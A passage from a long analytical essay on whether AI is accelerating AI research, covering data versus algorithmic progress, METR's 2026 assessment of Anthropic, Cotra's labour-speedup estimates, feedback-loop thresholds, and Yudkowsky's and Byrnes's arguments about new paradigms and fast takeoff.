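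A fixed stock of chips can also be large. A training run like Grok 4's is tens of billions of times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new algorithms useful, and nobody has had long to look for the newest ones. An explosion that began after a huge build-out of data centres might therefore produce more improvements than the historical record implies. One forum reader of *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* thought the results made a software explosion unlikely or slow, while another replied that if two changes had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what a third would do.

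Finding a third might itself take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An algorithm that helps only in large runs can look mediocre in a small test, so AI researchers short of compute for experiments might discard it.

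### Better data

Some of what these studies count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. A newer model that reaches the same loss with less text may have a better algorithm or better text, and Ho and colleagues said they couldn't distinguish between the two with their method.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that much algorithmic progress comes from better training text. It compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a newer Chinese model. Their designs and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to a larger training set aimed much more closely at the skills people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on unsorted web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Two companies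 that supply such material, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admitted that he offered no detailed evidence, but he proposed an experiment in which researchers would train old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together made the same compute go about 1.57 times as far each year. Over six years that is a factor of 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

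These models were tiny, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. Many improvements in design also made huge training runs possible, which a test with small models can't measure. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Filtering may therefore differ from the Transformer, whose benefit grows with scale.

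Better data could still make a software explosion more likely if AI can supply it. In early 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data explained this more easily than algorithms that need a lot of compute. Automated researchers could probably repeat much of the past work on web text, which largely consisted of trying different filters and training small models on the results. But filtering only selects from text that already exists, and Cunningham and colleagues regard it as a one-time gain.

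AI can also write new training text. A small model that learns from a larger one's output can need far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. This lowers the compute needed for existing abilities, but someone has to train the larger model first.

Practice tasks that a computer can score are more promising, because a model can learn from its own successes without copying a better model. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design such tasks, and Ho raises the possibility that better training environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion. This kind of learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it, but no one has measured how much scale matters.

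Millidge is more pessimistic. He thinks if developers need so many expert examples and hand-built environments, their models must still lack some central ability to learn. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would need only the skills used in AI research, but practice at those is unusually expensive to score because finding out whether an idea works often means training another model.

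## What do measurements of AI-assisted research show?

AI's contribution to research is hard to measure because research itself is hard to score, so evaluators mostly measure something easier. They test models on tasks a computer can mark, count how much code a company's engineers produce, or ask the engineers how much faster they work with AI. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on several kinds of evidence from inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic kept most of the important details secret.

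### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which jointly estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, and is about 50% when its ability matches the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were evaluated on mostly different benchmarks, as long as some overlap.

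A point on the index has no obvious meaning by itself. But if ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed, a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed multiple of compute. If a company's models used to improve each year by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, and now gain points twice as fast, their yearly improvement is equivalent to a hundredfold increase.

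The index becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few marking errors can change the index a lot.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran models on the same set, and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a five-hour horizon is predicted to complete half of the tasks that take skilled people five hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

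These estimates are imprecise. In a January note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the central estimate. According to a March note from METR (2026), the test has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the results depend heavily on which tasks are included. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The best models are now too capable for the test to measure well, so it is a poor way to detect a recent acceleration. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

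### METR inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

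METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

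Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast ability used to grow. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on the answer.

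METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share means AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone has raised it to about 1.3 times. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role.

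### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are among the data economists most need to work out whether a software explosion is possible.

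The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning about the future. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it counts against the argument that scarce compute would soon slow progress. But finding no bottleneck over a year in which a company keeps buying chips is little evidence of what would happen if its stock of chips were fixed.

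METR disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

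The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a little more cautious, calling it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold. The confidence interval for the benchmark trend includes 2, so that trend alone can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration is above or below that factor.

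### A jump or a steeper trend?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out the view that AI progress merely jumped once, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Anyone looking only at public models, he writes, could argue that progress continued at the old rate apart from a single step up in 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a line of models more capable than Opus, its previous best.

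*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, redraws METR's chart to test other explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If the new trend starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it, the growth rate is 1.69 times the earlier one. A one-time jump wouldn't show that progress will stay fast, but one would expect a steeper trend afterwards if researchers were using better models to build the next ones.

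Hiring may explain some of the change. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay suspects that progress has only recently become twice as fast and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026, but notes that the error bars are very wide.

Even a 1.5-fold acceleration would exceed some informed forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

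### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, the author of Bio Anchors, argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Let a be the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency and t the yearly growth of training compute, both in natural logarithms. Effective compute then grows by a + t. If this growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by

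2(a + t) − t = 2a + t,

which is 2 + t/a times as fast as before. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens this to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The range could be too low. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, as is usually estimated, algorithms would have to improve 3.5 times as fast. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho more recently estimated, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

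Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Initially, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires a labour speed-up of 2.5², or 6.25. If the extra progress then makes ideas 25% harder to find, keeping up that pace takes 25% more research effort. Labour has to become another 1.25² times as productive, which raises the required speed-up to about 9.8. Cotra guesses about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

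She means it is as if every researcher could think, read and do everything else ten times as fast, not as if Anthropic had ten times the staff, which would help less.

The result depends heavily on how much overall progress has accelerated and how much compute matters. This table assumes that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find.

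| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 3 times as fast | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of research spending. A 125-fold speed-up is hard to believe, since the highest estimates in Anthropic's informal staff polls were only about 12-fold. Cotra notes that the polls agree surprisingly well with her figure, but EconoTimes says METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much deliberation.

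Her inference shows how much AI would have to be contributing if METR is right, but it isn't separate evidence that AI is contributing that much. She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the speed-up would have to keep growing faster than research gets harder, and a single year of faster progress can't establish that it will.

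### Code, surveys and trials

Anthropic has also published a more direct measure, reporting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of this code while engineers directed and reviewed it. The company said the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

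A simple calculation converts code output into a rough estimate of research labour. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI doesn't help with anything else, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. If code output rises eightfold, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Moderately different elasticities hardly change the result, since the amount of code also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

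If every idea needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could free only the half of a researcher's day spent coding. The researcher could then have twice as many ideas and use twice as much code, but not eight times as much. So either researchers have found useful ways to do more coding per idea, or much of the new code has little value.

AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the labour speed-up falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining output is barely useful, the speed-up falls to about 1.5.

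Even the full 2.8 is well below Cotra's 10. With equal weights on labour and compute, it would make algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for all developers. This doesn't refute her, because the code figure is several months older and the calculation leaves out help with planning, reading and analysing experiments. But if overall progress has doubled, that other help must be large, or coding must have sped up a great deal since the spring.

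Other surveys give smaller numbers than Anthropic's polls. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Speed can rise by more than value because AI makes it easy to do tasks that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged AI's effect on their work in the past.

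*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which METR studied experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. METR found that tasks took the developers about 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

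A trial is much better evidence than a survey, but this one is out of date. METR began another in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues think AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but call their data only very weak evidence of how much.

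Self-reports have already led to disagreement about Anthropic's risks. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how the company had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. METR's own later assessment suggests the omission was serious.

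### Is the loop sustaining itself?

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop was strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiplied three quantities: the returns to research, r; the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch index; and the number of index points added by better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Given their estimates of the other two quantities, that requires each index point to increase research effort by at least 15%.

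For example, suppose r is 1 and making algorithms ten times as efficient adds 16.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort also rises tenfold, just enough to find the next tenfold improvement at the same pace. If each point raises it by 9%, effort rises only about fourfold, so progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% to engineers' productivity since coding agents appeared. They base this on a reported fourfold uplift over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ is about 4). Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold uplift over the same 16 points. They therefore conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, but they also say that the return has been increasing and could cross the threshold soon.

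Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% relies on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. The 15% depends on r, and published estimates of r range from well below 1 to about 4. If r were about 60% higher than the value Cunningham and colleagues used, the threshold would fall to 9% and the loop would already sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is compatible with Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up, because AI can make research much faster without sustaining an acceleration. Cotra uses a trend in Anthropic's internal benchmark scores to estimate how much AI helps researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues mainly use engineers' reports and past data on research to estimate how much more the next improvement would help.

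A tenfold speed-up could even be consistent with their 9%. If it came from a gain of 16 points, each point would have added about 15%. But dprkay puts the recent trend in METR's chart at about 29 points a year, and if the speed-up took a year at that rate, each point added only about 8%. This comparison is rough, because points on Anthropic's index may not be worth exactly the same as points on Epoch AI's, but it shows that a large speed-up alone doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed.

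Anthropic's progress also benefits from growing compute and a growing staff. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if both stopped growing. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the change in pace. But this doesn't mean that Anthropic could maintain the new pace if its compute stopped growing.

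### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce everything else in the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep improving at AI research much faster than at running a business or treating a patient.

This could happen if practice on tasks with clear answers is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while other work needs data that developers don't have. Progress might spread to the rest of the economy later, but a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't guarantee it. If each gain in algorithms adds less to broad capabilities than the one before, broad capabilities could grow steadily, or even slow down, during an explosion in narrow capabilities.

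Within AI research, AI can easily check whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but checking a new network design takes far more compute.

METR's main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is evidence of acceleration in something close to narrow capability. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR understood that, even within AI research, models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that models might soon do so.

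Revenue is a rough measure of broad capability, because customers pay for work that no benchmark includes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This looks like a clear acceleration.

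But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The total accelerates only because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Todd points out that revenue would be better evidence of an acceleration if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after it had become most of the market.

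### Sceptics and the example of mathematics

The futurist Ramez Naam made a sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam as arguing that an explosion is not imminent. METR's later findings make it harder to argue that AI has had little effect on AI research, but they don't refute Naam, because a doubling of the pace is far from an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

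Dwarkesh Patel moved in the opposite direction. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. METR's findings are part of his case, but his view also changed as he watched AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, and considered what this implied for AI research.

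The comparison with mathematics is reasonable because AI research is easier to check than most sciences. A computer can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss, speeds up training or raises a benchmark score. A model that learns to search for proofs by trying ideas and discarding the ones that fail may be able to look for better algorithms in the same way. In mathematics, AI has also progressed from exercises to original research without first becoming good at every kind of work.

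The main difference is how much compute it takes to check an idea. A computer can usually verify a formal proof with very little, so a model can try enormous numbers of ideas, but testing a new training method takes at least one training run. Progress like that in mathematics therefore seems most likely in parts of AI research where tests need little compute, such as making code run faster, and less likely in choosing research directions or designing the largest models. This objection is weaker if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, as Davidson suspects.

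One reader of Patel's essay objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

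## Could a new kind of AI make the compute-centric picture wrong?

Compute-centric models base their estimates on one way of building AI, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. If someone found a way of learning that needed far less compute, the estimates of how much training is needed for full automation, or how badly a chip shortage would slow research, would be of little use. Yudkowsky has made this argument against compute-based forecasts. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has made it against the idea that takeoff will come from language models.

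### Forecasts tied to one method

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacked Bio Anchors through an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988. That year the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain does 10 trillion operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for around the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008, but nobody knew how to use it to build human-level AI.

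Yudkowsky says the arrival date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. If the best known method needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, the wait is about 13 years. If someone discovers a method that needs 10²⁸ FLOP, the wait falls to less than two years, and forecasters could not have predicted that discovery from the compute trend.

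Yudkowsky compares predicting when human-level AI will arrive from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how brains use it or how a future AI would.

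AI's methods had already changed several times. In Moravec's day a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, so it was natural to leave out the compute needed for training. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. Nobody then had a standard way to improve a single model by using much more compute.

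Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's assumptions to the past. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute. They could also have matched anything deep learning had achieved by 2021 with methods from 2006 and about fifty times the compute. He found this absurd. The LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on GPT-2, since even tiny LSTMs needed far more than twice a Transformer's compute.

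### An upper bound on the date

*Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner and had once, not entirely seriously, offered even odds on 2030.

Karnofsky answered that Bio Anchors is more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. He argued that once developers can afford a brute-force method, somebody will use either that method or a cheaper one, so new discoveries can only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same argument in her report. But she also thought that a shortage of data or slow testing could hold AI back, so she treated her figures as rough central estimates. She expected them to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the 2020s and understate it for the second half of the century.

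Karnofsky also said he would take the comparison with 20 watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, and if machines with an insect's power supply had roughly an insect's abilities. Computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Scaling laws give today's forecasters a measured link between compute and performance, which Moravec didn't have.

An upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He thought that GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain with the same design and training, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has tried exactly this, because developers have changed both the design and the training. But models descended from GPT-3 are now far better than GPT-4, so his suspicion was a poor reason to doubt forecasts based on compute.

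In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Cotra's largest mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, then assumed that progress would be slower than the study's results showed. She and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. With the newer growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI. Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that 2050 was too late, because either deep learning would succeed well before then or researchers would have decades to find something better.

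Karnofsky's defence works for the date of transformative AI, but not for the speed of takeoff. Davidson's median of three years assumes that full automation requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute as his 20% mark. If a new method arrived early and needed little compute, companies might cross that gap in one training run, on hardware they had already bought for other purposes.

### Quick returns and slow ones

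In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and described three possible answers. In a "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work might bring a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain would raise the total to only 6.915. In a "combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, much as better technology always has. In an explosion, each gain leads quickly to a larger one.

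As in 2008, he thought human evolution was evidence against the fizzle. A human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he argued that it would be far larger if each step up in intelligence required exponentially more hardware. He therefore attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

The speed of reinvestment matters as much as the size of the return. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% an hour. If the gains are reinvested, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expected an AI to improve its own code for as long as it could before doing anything as slow as building chip factories.

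Fermi's reactor shows the same effect. Its neutron intensity took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

In deep learning, many of the most important improvements have no effect until a long training run is over, much like the delayed neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. This delay is a good reason to expect a slower explosion than Yudkowsky described, but it depends on present methods. An algorithm that learned in days on a few chips would remove most of the delay.

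### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects such an algorithm. He believes language models will never be able to complete very ambitious projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. People can do this, so some algorithm can. Byrnes thinks this algorithm has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet, and that whoever finds it will have superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a week. He expects a small group to find it in a world otherwise much like today's.

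This is close to Yudkowsky's old picture of a small team with the right theory, except that Byrnes doesn't need a seed AI that rewrites itself. He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how strongly it resists improvement. Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be so low after the discovery that a few human researchers will be enough. Once an AI can do excellent AI research, he adds, it will already be excellent at everything else, so recursive self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the process.

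### What the brain proves

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as 100 million copies of much the same small circuit, which start with random settings and learn from experience. The plan for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to revise it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used this one design to invent farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still unknown.

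People also learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of 20, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's training data contained. The brain's size doesn't seem to explain this. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, which is only 7.4 times less text than Chinchilla used and still hundreds of times more than a person gets. The comparison is loose, since people don't spend their lives learning to predict text, but it suggests that they learn in a different way or start with a great deal built in.

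Another possible explanation is that people have other sources of data. A teenager may learn to drive in thirty hours, but only after almost two decades of seeing and moving around. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that the senses can account for the gap, because deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Children can also choose what to explore and ask about. In theory, this could make learning efficient enough to explain the whole gap, but Gwern doesn't think the things they choose are very informative.

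Yudkowsky goes further and says that a mind could use less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance can take no more than about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. But many slow processors working in parallel often can't imitate a fast chip, even though the chip can imitate them, so some tasks should take the chip much less computation. He also argues that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. This is less relevant, since a brain could waste energy and still use every operation well.

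All this is good evidence that an AI could learn from much less data than today's models use, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or that anyone will find it soon. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared animal brains for learning, and neuroscientists have looked for the brain's methods for decades without success. Some of Byrnes's readers suspected that language models already do roughly what the cortex does and lack only what other parts of the brain contribute. If so, developers could add the missing parts to existing models.

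### How big a jump?

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could run on a single gaming graphics card, and could even learn from scratch on one. He estimates that training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training would take at most 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, could do a little over half of that in two weeks, which roughly fits his guess that training would take a couple of weeks on this kind of equipment.

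Grok 4's training compute was 25,000 times Byrnes's figure. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, closing that gap would take about nine years. Byrnes's figure is also one-fiftieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated for a person's years of learning. If their estimate is right, the new algorithm would have to be far more efficient than the brain it imitates.

Byrnes's boldest forecast is that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence. He argues that language models became useful early because they copy human writing. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and most of the difficulty would come before anyone noticed it. Once it could match people, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and let many copies share what they had learned.

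Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version would come first. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, but a large company could afford that and would probably combine the system with language models. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also points out that developers needed many years to get from the core idea of a modern language model to today's models, even though a thirty-page guide could explain that core.

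AlphaGo Zero gives some idea of how much compute AI might need to go far beyond the best humans. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human players' ability. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the world champion is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he thinks would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that already matches top human experts, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

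Byrnes asked what could slow takeoff down, since every easy advantage, such as speed or copying, would be available at once. Greenblatt answers that an inefficient early version would have to be gradually made as efficient as a brain. His account fits the history of AI better, because chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur to superhuman play. He thinks a new method could make takeoff faster, but the companies with the most chips would still reach it first.

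### Would someone have found it already?

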